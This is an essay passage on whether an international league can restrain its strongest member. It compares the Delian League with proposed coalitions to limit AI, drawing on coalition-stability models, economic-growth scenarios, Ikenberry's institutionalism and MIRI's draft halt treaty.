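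A higher threshold can also expose the weakest member to expulsion. With powers of 6, 8 and 10, all three members hold together under majority rule. Under the 60 per cent rule, the two strongest have 18 out of 24, which is enough to expel the third. The member with 10 would then hold 10 out of 18, or 56 per cent, which is not enough to expel its partner. The pair is self-enforcing, so the member with 8 can safely join in expelling the weakest. Acemoglu and colleagues make the general point that a higher threshold can stabilise small coalitions that would otherwise fall apart, and so destroy larger ones.

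| Power of the strongest member (the others have 6 and 8) | Majority rule | 60 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All three stay | The two strongest expel the third |
| 13 | All three stay | All three stay |
| 14.3 | The strongest rules alone | All three stay |
| 23.0 | The strongest rules alone | The strongest rules alone |

That expulsion can harm the member with 8 if the strongest member is growing. If the strongest starts at 10 and gains 10 per cent a year, it reaches 12.1 in year 2. It then has just over 60 per cent of the pair's power and can rule alone. Under majority rule, the original league of three would have lasted until year 4. A member with 8 that looked two years ahead would refuse to expel the weakest, and the 60 per cent rule would then keep the league together until year 8. Compared with majority rule, the 60 per cent rule can therefore halve the league's life or double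 it, depending on whether the member with 8 looks ahead.

Payments to the leader have much the same effect as faster growth. In the earlier example, the members have powers of 6, 8 and 13. If nobody grows but the two weaker members hand over 5 per cent of their power each year to pay for enforcement, after one year the leader has 13.7 and the others have 13.3 combined. The leader can then rule alone under majority rule. Under the 60 per cent rule, this takes six years. Each transfer both weakens the other members and strengthens the leader, as commutation did at Athens. If the leader had paid the 0.7 itself, it would have had 12.3 against their 14.

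### How people play the game

The model's players foresee every later expulsion. Jandoc and Juarez (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, tested whether people do. They had 132 students at the University of Hawaii play a version of the game up to 15 times each, in groups of three with powers of 20, 35 and 45. The players usually competed for five dollars. The theory predicts that all three will stay together every time.

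In the early games, at least half of the groups ended with one player taking everything. The three-way coalition formed in about 30 per cent of early games and about 40 per cent of later ones. The player with 35 proposed a pact with the weakest player 73 per cent of the time, and players with 20 accepted about half of the two-person pacts offered to them. Given how often weak players accepted, the player with 35 did better by proposing that pact, which earned $2.84 on average, than by proposing that all three stay together, which earned $1.80.

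Chios and Lesbos, two members of the Delian League, made a similar mistake when they helped Athens disarm Samos. The experiment is some evidence that people make this mistake even when the rules are simple and they know the exact balance of power. But the students also learned, and by the final game about half of the groups kept all three members and about 40 per cent ended with two, which leaves only about a tenth under a single player. States in a new kind of league would have no practice games, and a member that lost its independence could not start again with a new allotment of power.

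### One authority or one economy

The AI version of this view often starts from the idea of a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and how territory is allocated. Bostrom thinks life originating on Earth will more likely than not form one eventually. His main reasons are that societies have, over the long run, moved from bands to chiefdoms to states and international bodies, and that one group may gain a decisive lead in a technology such as AI and use it to stop others from catching up.

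A singleton need not be an empire. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as one, and even a moral code that spreads because people who follow it give preferential treatment to others who do. If breaches are easy enough to detect and punish, outsiders gain by adopting the code, and it could end up governing everyone without a ruler. A worldwide agreement on AI limits that worked like this could be a singleton without its strongest member ruling the others. Bostrom's forecast that the world will come under one authority therefore only partly supports the pessimistic view, since someone could accept it and still hope that the authority will be a league.

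Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how one country could become dominant without attacking anybody. At present, if two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. That might change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can take over both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to reinvest. Its growth rate would rise with the size of its economy, so the larger country would pull away.

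The essay illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. If two economies start at 60 and 40, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, the smaller has reached only 100 when the larger reaches 600, and the ratio is 6 to 1. The equation cannot hold for long, because it makes output infinite at a fixed date. Forethought expects growth to stop at the limits of technology, after which the others would catch up. The leader could avoid this by using its temporary lead to seize resources that nobody yet owns, above all the solar energy that never reaches Earth.

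Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everybody else. Forethought thinks the country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share, and notes that the United States and its allies together already exceed it. It thinks the most likely route is for such a bloc to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending its controls on chip exports.

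That bloc would itself be a league with a strongest member. If it had just over half of world output, the United States would make up nearly half of the bloc, much like the member with 13 out of 27. Forethought raises the same worry with 100 people who each control an equal share of output. If 51 of them outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to start the process.

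A model by Acemoglu and colleagues reaches a less bleak conclusion. Under majority rule, coalitions of players with nearly equal power are self-enforcing only at sizes of 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and so on, each one less than a power of two. In a group of 100, a bloc of 51 would not last, because 31 of its members could expel the other 20. A bloc of 63, also a majority, would last, so 37 people would lose everything but no one else would be expelled. This result depends on nearly equal power, which countries do not have.

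### Promises, growth and outsiders

All of these arguments become weaker if members can bind themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues rule out binding promises because nobody can write an enforceable contract about future political decisions. This assumption fits the Delian League, where the Athenians could override their own oath to Chalcis. The model shows what happens to a league when promises are worthless, but it assumes that they are rather than proving it. Whether promises can bind is the main point in dispute, since people who trust charters believe that some promises can be made damaging to break.

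Forethought suggests that countries might use AI to make commitments that others could believe, though it does not explain how. It puts more weight on shared ideology, because democracies united against authoritarian states may not expect some members to find an equally strong reason to exclude the rest. But Athens's league had a common cause in the war with Persia, and that did not protect Thasos. The experiment is slightly more encouraging. In many groups, a stronger player could have expelled its last partner but did not, even though it had made no promise to refrain. Jandoc and Juarez suggest that such players may have cared about fairness or hoped for similar treatment in later games. However, the stakes were small, and a player who was strong in one game might be weak in the next, which is seldom true of states.

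The claim that a higher threshold only delays the league's end depends on steady growth. Suppose the strongest member again starts at 13 and gains 10 per cent on the others in the first year, but this gain then halves each year, to 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. Its power levels off just below 16. It still passes 14 in the first year and breaks a league under majority rule, but it never reaches the 21 needed to break one under the 60 per cent rule.

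Technological leads have usually faded as competitors copied them. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an online summary of a study from the American research organisation RAND, cites Britain's early monopoly of machinery and American dominance in semiconductors as examples. Imitation is also Forethought's main reason for doubting that a leading country would outgrow the rest. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, and companies in the leading country would compete to sell their AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably still outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

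In the full RAND study, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated two competing blocs thousands of times, with widely varying assumptions about how fast technology spreads and how strongly success in AI leads to further success. The gap eventually closed in 20 to 24 per cent of runs. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining runs the gap was set to widen, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma chose the ranges of assumptions to cover extreme possibilities. About 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps came from runs in which a lead in AI technology directly sped up its own growth, so the result depends heavily on whether AI can accelerate AI research in that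 way.

Sytsma also tested what happens when the follower reacts late. In runs that would otherwise have led to a hundredfold gap, the follower began to resist once the leader was five times richer, for example by restricting the leader's access to chips. Even the strongest measures prevented the hundredfold gap in only 12 per cent of cases where AI was accelerating its own progress, compared with 93 per cent where it was not, though only about 80 runs were of the latter kind. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes the bad outcome for the weaker side, in which countries without advanced AI of their own lose so much economic and political leverage that they can never compete again.

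Power can also accumulate through the league itself, as it did at Athens, but the original model keeps each player's power fixed. Jandoc and Juarez (2017) let the winners grow stronger according to their share of the prize and let the losers take part in later rounds. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* reports that when power changes in this way, self-enforcement can fail unless there are limits on how power is distributed or which coalitions can form. A coalition that looks safe at first may therefore become unsafe as its own success shifts the balance of power.

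The Acemoglu model also has no outsiders, so a player loses nothing by expelling its partners. A real leader may need those partners against a rival, and they may be able to change sides. But a rival can shorten an empire's life without preventing the empire, as Sparta and Persia did when they brought Athens down some 70 years after the Delian League began.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* deliberately sets aside the chance that other countries would use force to stop one from pulling ahead. A commenter on the copy posted to the online forum LessWrong thinks that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a long enough head start in self-improving AI, provided that the others did not attack it or cut off its trade. That is a large condition, since countries that expected permanent subordination would have strong reasons to do both. But they could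 act only while they were still strong enough, and in a league that included every major power, they would have no help from outside. Bostrom points out that a badly governed state today may be invaded, lose its people to emigration or fall behind better-run competitors, and that none of these checks would work on a bad singleton.

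## The view that rules and rivals can hold the strongest member in check

People who think a league can avoid becoming an empire argue that its leader can make promises it would suffer for breaking, and that rivals can hold it back if it breaks them anyway. They also point out that a league can ask every member, including the leader, to give up some strength, instead of building up the leader's forces as Athens' allies did.

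### Why a strong state might bind itself

In *After Victory*, the American political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000) examined what states do when winning a major war leaves them far more powerful than anyone else. They can dominate the others, abandon them to their quarrels, or try to build an order that the others will support willingly. To build such an order, the winner must persuade weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. Ikenberry argues that it can do this by accepting rules that "limit the returns to power". Under such rules, a state that gains an advantage cannot use it to take everything, and the losers know that their losses are limited and temporary.

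Restraint can serve the leader because coercion takes a lot of resources. Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, gives the American occupation of Iraq as an example. The United States had failed to bring its main allies into the war, so it had to bargain with governments one at a time for support. Under standing rules, many obligations to provide that support would already have existed. A state that expects to decline can also use its strongest years to settle rules that will still suit it when it can no longer impose them.

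Whether this is a good bargain depends on how long the leader expects to stay on top. Suppose domination would bring it 8 a year for 20 years, or 160 in total, while a shared order would bring 5 a year for 50 years, or 250. Restraint would then be the better choice. But if the leader could dominate for all 50 years, it would get 400 and have no selfish reason to hold back. Ikenberry accepts this. He writes that the United States would have an incentive to reduce its commitments only if its officials thought their country's supremacy would last forever. A state that led the world in AI might well expect its supremacy to last that long.

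Weaker states also need reasons to believe the leader's promises, and voting rules provide some. If common decisions require the other members' consent, the leader has to win them over or break the rules openly, which warns them while they may still be able to respond. But the protection depends on how votes are assigned. In a league of three members with powers of 6, 8 and 13, votes in proportion to power would let the leader carry any decision with one partner. Giving every member a veto would prevent that, but the leader could then use its own veto to avoid punishment.

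Openness also makes a state's promises easier to believe. Democracies settle much of their foreign policy in public, and other governments can lobby them before they decide. Ikenberry calls these chances to lobby "voice opportunities". He contrasts this with the settlement of 1815, after the Napoleonic Wars, when a proposed general guarantee of security failed mainly because the states could not make binding commitments. Russia's policy, for example, depended on the personal views of Tsar Alexander.

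A right to leave limits what the leader can demand, since a member will leave once the demands outweigh the benefits of membership. But the right is useful only to a member that could survive outside the league. A city that had already given up its fleet could not have made much use of this right against Athens.

Ikenberry's main evidence is what the United States did after 1945. At the height of its power, it helped create the United Nations, new institutions for world finance and trade, and NATO, its military alliance with Canada and much of Western Europe. These arrangements survived the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, and the allies did not combine against the one remaining superpower.

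The American case is weaker evidence of self-restraint than it first appears. Ikenberry concedes that even in Europe "the actual restraints on American policy were minimal". In East Asia the United States made separate agreements with individual countries and kept more freedom of action, partly because it was more dominant there and wanted less from its allies. A leader seems to bind itself mainly to states whose help it needs. If AI systems and robots could replace its allies' workers and factories, it might need very little help. Randall Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's *After Victory* but doubts its central idea that institutions can bind powerful states.

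Under President Trump, the United States has since left several of the institutions that were supposed to restrain it, including United Nations bodies and agreements on climate and human rights (*Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?*, 2026). In *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Maben (2026) asked whether the order was now more likely to collapse. Ikenberry said that it was and that the administration was actively trying to dismantle it. He still thought institutions were hard to kill, since a president needs an act of Congress to take the country out of NATO, though he can hollow out the alliance without one. Democracy makes a leader's promises easier to check, but it also lets voters undo them, and Ikenberry expected other governments to distrust any later American return to cooperation because a future president could reverse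 it again.

The United States led this order for 80 years by Ikenberry's count, slightly longer than the Delian League lasted. Self-restraint can therefore last a long time, but once American leaders changed their minds, no rule or ally could make them keep restraining themselves.

### Rivals and other counterweights

A counterweight, which does not depend on the leader's goodwill, may be an outside power that members could join, or a member strong enough to resist the leader or withhold something it needs. In the balance-of-power theory that Ikenberry wanted to improve on, states respond to a threatening concentration of power by arming themselves or forming alliances, and treat promises as temporary.

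During the Cold War, the United States had a reason to treat Western Europe well because it wanted European support against the Soviet Union. Ikenberry himself thinks the formal alliance would probably not have emerged without that rivalry. Rivalry alone explains less about why the United States stayed in the alliance after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Rules and habits of cooperation probably helped preserve the alliance for the next three decades.

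Once a leading state no longer wants to keep its promises, rival powers restrain it more than the promises do. The Spartan fleet that finally defeated Athens restrained it far more than the oath Athens had sworn to Chalcis. Written rules still help the states that might resist, because a clear rule lets them agree on when the leader has gone too far.

A league on AI limits would need counterweights such as control over parts of the chip supply, because the most obvious counterweight, a rival building equally powerful AI, would mean running the race that the limits exist to stop. Nuclear weapons are an existing counterweight, and Ikenberry thinks they still add stability to relations among China, Russia and the West. But advanced AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance by making a first strike more tempting. If so, halting AI would also help preserve a counterweight that states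 already have.

### Limiting power instead of pooling it

Pooling money and ships strengthened Athens, whereas agreements to limit arms weaken their strongest members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites two treaties in which the strongest states accepted limits on the weapons that made them strong. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and a 1991 treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each.

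A limit that binds the leader can keep a league together without making the leader weaker. In the league with powers of 6, 8 and 13, a strongest member that gained 10 per cent a year on the others could rule alone after one year. If all three accept a limit that stops this growth, the strongest stays at 13 and the other two, with 14 between them, can still restrain it.

A limit with gaps gives much less protection. If the strongest member still gained 2 per cent a year through activities outside the limit, its power would pass 14 in year 4. Under the rule that requires 60 per cent of the total power to expel a member, it would need 21, which it would not reach until year 25. A partial limit and a high threshold together could therefore hold a league together for a generation, though neither would do so alone.

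Any limit on AI would have gaps of this kind. It would not restrict economies or ordinary armed forces, and a state that already had the most chips could still use them to run existing AI systems. Enforcement would also require inspectors, intelligence agencies and, as a last resort, weapons, and the strongest members would supply most of these, so the league would still pool some force. But it wouldn't add to the leader's main advantage every year, as tribute did at Athens, and the member furthest ahead in AI would give up the most. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

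### A coalition led by the United States and China

That plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns of human extinction from AI. It would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until developers could build it safely. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues want every country to join eventually, but put the United States and China in charge because they are furthest ahead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

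The treaty would limit the computation used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for some leading systems in 2025, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and would need about two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone cheating with a small hidden cluster would progress very slowly.

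Better methods would quickly weaken this cap, since each year they cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. After four years at that rate, a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what once took 81 times as many. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI systems more capable. Otherwise the state with the best researchers could keep pulling ahead while obeying the limit on training.

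An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the coalition and supervise a technical body that does the daily work. The two states would have to agree on every new measure, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. None of the larger permitted training runs could begin until an American and a Chinese inspector were both present and had approved it in writing. Each country would also use its own satellites and spies to check on the other. Ikenberry would expect a government as closed as China's to have trouble making believable promises, but this design relies much more on checking than on trust.

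Scher and colleagues also describe stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that let either side permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or states could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party withdrew. These safeguards would hold both sides in check even if neither trusted the other, provided nobody could secretly disable them.

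The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the proposal to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Second World War Allies, and calls it "a temporary but vital alliance born of necessity". The essay argues that governments would cooperate with their rivals if they took superintelligence as seriously as Churchill took Hitler, but accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat.

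The essay's first example, the Greek alliance that fought Persia from 481 to 479 BC, is an awkward choice because the Delian League grew out of it the year after it defeated the invasion. A temporary alliance can leave its members used to fighting under the strongest of them, and that state may find a new reason to lead. Unlike the danger from an invading army, the danger from superintelligence would also last as long as people had the chips and knowledge to build it. The coalition would therefore end only if its two leaders decided to end it.

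### Joint rule and self-exemption

A league with two leaders might keep either one from turning it into an empire, but the two could still rule the rest together. The draft gives the other members very little say.

| Matter | United States and China | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the treaty | Can do it if they agree | Can make recommendations |
| Larger permitted training runs | Either can refuse approval | Need approval from both |
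| Inspecting a suspected site | Must both agree | Can ask for an inspection |
| Regular budget | Pay it | Owe nothing |

The budget is better for the smaller members than Athenian tribute was, because they don't pay for the force that restrains them. But the technical body would work for the states that fund it, and it would have to give the United States and China everything it learned about data centres in the other countries they supervised.

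The terms for leaving the coalition are also harsh. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other states could seize or bomb its data centres. Thasos surrendered its ships after it had left the Delian League and been defeated, but a member of this coalition would have to give up its chips before it could leave. The danger of superintelligence may justify that rule, but a departing member would lose much of its bargaining power. The same terms would formally apply to the United States and China, but in practice only China could enforce them against the United States, and only the United States could enforce them against China.

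Scher and colleagues reply that joint supervision of AI by two governments would concentrate power less than the alternative. Without a halt, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, which would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. The draft also forbids states to use enforcement as a pretext for annexing territory or changing a foreign government.

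The coalition model suggests another reason to doubt that the two leaders would rule the rest completely. Unequal pairs are unstable, so whichever leader was falling behind would have an interest in keeping other states strong enough to help it, though it would have to recognise this in time.

The strongest member may also enforce the rules on others while ignoring them itself. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country had always known that "the strongest would exempt themselves when convenient" from international rules (Berry and Shelton, 2026, *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'*).

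Under the draft treaty, a surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Either could presumably also block a finding that it had broken the treaty, or that an attack it had made in the treaty's name was unnecessary. The two could still check each other through routine monitoring, their own intelligence and the threat of retaliation. Smaller states would mostly have to rely on the two powers' distrust of each other. Denying a vote to the state under suspicion would remove these vetoes, though it might also make the two powers less willing to sign.

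### Proposals for the other states

Smaller states could protect themselves by building their own counterweight. Asian Century Institute's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney at Davos 2026* reports that Canada is cooperating with other democracies on AI so that it will not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyper-scalers are the giant cloud-computing companies.

*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, sets out a more detailed plan called modular sovereignty. Europe, Japan, South Korea and perhaps others would share what is too expensive for one country, such as computing power and large training runs, while each kept control over how it used the results. They would aim to have enough alternatives to keep dependence on foreign AI from becoming political subordination, without trying to match the United States or China.

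In June 2026, the American government ordered the company Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its most advanced AI systems. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the systems for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A hospital or power grid that ran on such a system could lose it in the same way, which is the kind of dependence that worries Brookings.

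Under the plan, members would receive access in return for what they contributed, and major decisions would need a supermajority so that no single member could control or obstruct the others. Members could still pursue their own projects or work with American and Chinese companies. Rewarding contributions would probably give the richest members the most access, so restraining them would depend largely on the voting rule.

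Brookings acknowledges the plan's weaknesses. The plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, whereas five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 alone, much of it for AI. Japan's most promising project, Noetra, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which would leave it exposed to American export rules. Washington could also punish the group by restricting chip sales. The group's best protection is that American companies need its members' products, including memory chips and the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold these products, but American officials would still have to take this dependence into account.

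Modular sovereignty would make the middle powers harder to coerce, but its members would build more AI capacity instead of agreeing to limit it. Any joint training run large enough to compete with American or Chinese systems would break the limits that Scher and colleagues propose. However, middle powers that built this capacity first would have more to bargain with if the United States and China later asked them to join a halt.

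Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that democracies coordinate their rules on AI, share advanced chips with trusted partners and keep the chips from adversaries. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) responds that membership should be wider from the start. Ryan argues that such a group could not see what was happening in the countries it excluded, and that those countries would have little reason to follow rules they had not helped to write. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten members and non-members alike.

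Ryan proposes giving a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition the power to certify the most dangerous AI systems and, if necessary, restrict them. The United Nations would work with regional organisations and independent assessors, and the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would have a central role in setting testing standards. This would make it harder for one state to write rules that suited only itself.

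Ryan's proposal would not by itself make the strongest states obey. Ryan recalls that an attempt to add inspections to the treaty banning biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. Ryan takes this as a reason to start designing inspections early, but it also shows that a powerful state can defeat a widely supported plan by refusing to take part. Smaller states could restrain the leading state through votes in a world body only if they had something it wanted, so Ryan's proposal needs counterweights like those Brookings describes.

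### What a delay is worth

People who doubt that a league can restrain its strongest member forever may still want one, because a delay can be valuable. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause could substantially reduce the risk from AI, though it might not be enough. Researchers could use the time to learn how to keep advanced AI under control, and governments could prepare for mass unemployment and guard against a few people gaining too much power. If one state later pulled far ahead, it would be more likely to be able to control its AI, and other states might be better protected against that state.

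The leader could also use the extra time to add chips, improve its other technologies or learn from inspections how to hide a secret project. Even a perfect limit would protect the other members only while it lasted. Suppose a ten-year halt keeps the league's members at 6, 8 and 13, and the strongest then starts gaining 10 per cent a year again. It could rule alone one year after the halt ended. If the two weaker members had grown by 2 per cent a year during the halt while the leader stood still, they would have a combined 17.1, and the leader would need three years to overtake them, only two more than if they had not grown.

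A delay is worth most if the members use it to change what happens afterwards, because an agreement that simply expired would return them to much the same contest. They could install shutdown switches or set up a shared AI project before anyone resumed the race. Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt might end only once researchers had spent years solving safety problems and an internationally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously.

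The leaders may not wait for such conditions. Scher and colleagues expect governments to weigh the risk that someone else is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. The state most confident of winning a new race would have the least reason to keep waiting, and it would probably be the strongest member.

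## The view that leadership by the strongest is accepted and worth having

The strongest member of a league seldom wants to give up its lead, and some people think the other members should not want it to either. Somebody has to pay for the common defence and stop the members from fighting one another. The strongest member can do both, and its leadership may be better than whatever would replace it.

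### The Athenians' own defence

In 432 BC Corinth and other cities urged Sparta to go to war with Athens. Athenian envoys who were in Sparta on other business asked to speak. According to Thucydides, they wanted to slow the decision and remind the Spartans how powerful Athens was, not to answer the charges against their city.

Thucydides has the Athenian envoys say that others offered Athens its empire, and that fear, honour and self-interest kept Athens from giving it up. Part of the fear was that any ally that left would go over to Sparta. The envoys said that the weak had always been subject to the strong, and that Athens deserved its power. Their best argument was that Athens used less force than it could have. They said the allies were used to dealing with Athens as equals and so were quick to complain. Other empires escaped such complaints because, in the translation that *Athens and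 Its Allies* quotes, "where force can be used, law is not needed". The envoys predicted that Sparta would be even less popular if it took Athens' place.

That prediction came true. After Athens lost the war, the Spartan commander Lysander set up narrow oligarchies in many of its former allies, and these executed their opponents in large numbers. By 378 Athens could recruit many of its old subjects into a new league against Sparta.

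The three motives explain why Athens kept its empire, but they give nobody else a reason to want Athens to keep it. The envoys even admitted that most Greeks hated Athenian rule. Their point about law is more promising, but Athens could abandon the restraint it describes whenever it chose.

### Whether the allies preferred Athens

The British historian Geoffrey de Ste. Croix argued in 1954 that ordinary people in the allied cities wanted Athens to stay. His essay *The Character of the Athenian Empire*, which Low reprints, uses Thucydides' detailed narrative to dispute Thucydides' general claim that the allies longed to revolt. In the narrative, a wealthy minority usually revolts, while the common people hold back or go along unwillingly.

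At Mytilene in 427, a Spartan commander gave the common people heavy arms to attack the besieging Athenians. The people mutinied at once, and the city's rulers had to surrender. At Mende, in the north, a few citizens let the Spartans in, and the common people later attacked the garrison. At Chios in 412, the plotters hid their plans from the people until a Spartan force arrived. When the Athenian army in Sicily was close to surrender in 413, the Syracusans offered freedom to any islanders who deserted, but few accepted.

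De Ste. Croix thought that poorer people in the allied cities supported Athens because it protected them from their own oligarchs. The Athenian juries that heard serious cases from these cities tended to side with democrats, and a hostile pamphleteer of the time, now known as the Old Oligarch, complained about it. In 411 Phrynichus, an Athenian oligarch, warned his fellow plotters that the allies would not welcome an oligarchy at Athens. He said the allies expected the Athenian upper classes to put them to death without trial, and saw the Athenian people as their refuge. De Ste. Croix gave this warning great weight because it damaged Phrynichus' own party, though Phrynichus was a devious politician in the middle of an argument. If de Ste. Croix is right, many poorer allies valued the Athenian courts more than anything else about the empire, even though the courts' power over the allies is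 a sign of empire.

Critics replied that this preference was weaker than it looked. *Athens and Its Allies* quotes Donald Bradeen's view that for most Greeks freedom was "the most important of blessings". Bradeen also doubted that the poor really governed the allied democracies, since few cities could afford to pay them for holding office. Other historians think civil conflict in Greek cities was more often between rival elite factions than between the poor and the rich.

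Jacqueline de Romilly, a French scholar of Thucydides, objected that a small city caught between two armies does what it must, so its actions are weak evidence of its opinions. Allies revolted when Athens looked weak and help was near, and often submitted again when the Athenians came back. After earlier revolts, Athens had taken hostages and probably exiled or killed some of its opponents, which gave everyone else a reason to keep quiet. In her view, a history of allied opinion based on the cities' actions would end up describing who was winning the war.

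De Romilly's objection weakens the evidence on both sides, because a revolt with a Spartan fleet in the harbour is also poor evidence that a city hated Athens. The most useful cases are those where people stood by Athens when that was the more dangerous choice. Iasus, a town in Asia Minor, was on Athens' side in 405, when Lysander stormed it and killed its 800 male citizens. Samos stayed loyal to the end. But the Samian democrats had killed or exiled about 600 of their upper class in 412, and could expect no mercy if Athens fell. They may have preferred Athens at first, but by the end of the war they also depended on it.

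De Ste. Croix later narrowed his claim. In 1972 he wrote that the poor had no reason to stay in the empire if their city could be sure of remaining independent outside it. Few cities could, because Persia or some local power would probably have taken them. So the evidence suggests that many people preferred Athens to other possible masters, but nobody offered them a league of equals that could also keep Persia out.

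### Who gained and who paid

Finley's essay in Low's collection assessed the gains and losses from the Athenian empire rather than its popularity. Perhaps 10,000 Athenians, about 8 to 10 per cent of the citizens and mostly poor, received confiscated land or the rent from it. The standing fleet of 100 triremes needed 20,000 men when all of it was at sea, and many of them were Athenians paid to row. Finley also argued that the empire made it possible to pay poor citizens for holding office. He concluded that it benefited the poorer half of the Athenians to an extent unknown in the Roman empire or in modern ones. Rich Athenians acquired estates abroad and avoided the taxes that so large a navy would otherwise have required.

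The allies' losses are harder to add up. Many saved money by giving up their fleets. The ten triremes that Mytilene sent to Athens in 428 cost it about five talents a month in wages, even at half a drachma a day for each man. Two months of those wages equalled a year's tribute from Lampsacus, on the Hellespont. If the allies raised the tribute as Greek cities usually raised taxes, the rich paid it. In return, the allies got protection from Persia, fewer local wars and a sea almost free of pirates. A poor man in an allied city could therefore gain overall, unless his land went to Athenian settlers, while his rich neighbour lost money and political power.

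Archaeological evidence does not settle whether Athenian rule made the allies poorer. The Greek cities of Asia Minor put up few large buildings under Athens, which some scholars have taken as a sign that it impoverished them. Robin Osborne, also in Low's collection, answers that cities outside the empire built in much the same way. Finley thought that the total burden on the allies could not be worked out.

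Athens's control over its allies' access to grain and harbours can't be measured in money. Athenian officials at the Hellespont, the strait that leads towards the Black Sea, controlled purchases of the grain passing through. A decree of 426 let the northern town of Methone import a fixed amount each year if it registered with them. In 432 Pericles had shut the city of Megara out of every harbour in the empire. Finley found no sign that Athens used this control to favour its own merchants, but he thought that, short of war, it had no better tool for rewarding friends and punishing enemies. A city that needed Athenian permission to buy grain could rely on its supply only while Athens remained friendly.

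### When the strongest member pays more than its share

In some alliances the leader bears a disproportionate share of the cost. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, tried to explain why the United States spent a larger share of its income on defence than its NATO allies did. They treat deterrence as a public good, which benefits every member whether or not it has paid. If the alliance deters an attack, Luxembourg is as safe as the United States. Each government therefore buys more forces only as long as each additional unit is worth its cost to that government's own country. It ignores the benefit to its allies, and the more they spend, the less it needs to spend.

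Olson and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose a unit of defence costs 6. The first unit is worth almost 20 to Big Atlantis and almost 10 to Little Atlantis, and the value of each further unit falls steadily until a tenth adds almost nothing. On its own, Big Atlantis would buy 7 units and Little Atlantis would buy 4. As allies, they share whatever either buys. Big Atlantis still buys 7. That is more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys none and gets a third of the total benefit free.

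The two countries also end up with too little defence. An eighth unit would be worth 5 to Big Atlantis and 2.5 to Little Atlantis. Together they value it at 7.5, more than its cost of 6, but neither will buy it alone.

Real alliances are less lopsided. A country that has spent heavily on defence becomes reluctant to spend more, while a small ally that gets most of its defence free can afford to add some. But the small ally has an advantage in bargaining. The leader cannot easily threaten to abandon it, because its fall would strengthen their common enemy. The leader also has less to gain from bargaining hard, since a small country can add only a little to the common forces.

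Olson and Zeckhauser tested the model on 1964 figures for 14 of NATO's 15 members, leaving out Iceland, which had no armed forces. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, Belgium 3.7 per cent, Denmark 3.3 and Luxembourg 1.7. When they ranked the members by the size of their economies and by the share they spent on defence, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. The United States accounted for 60 per cent of the 14 countries' combined output and about 71 per cent of their military spending.

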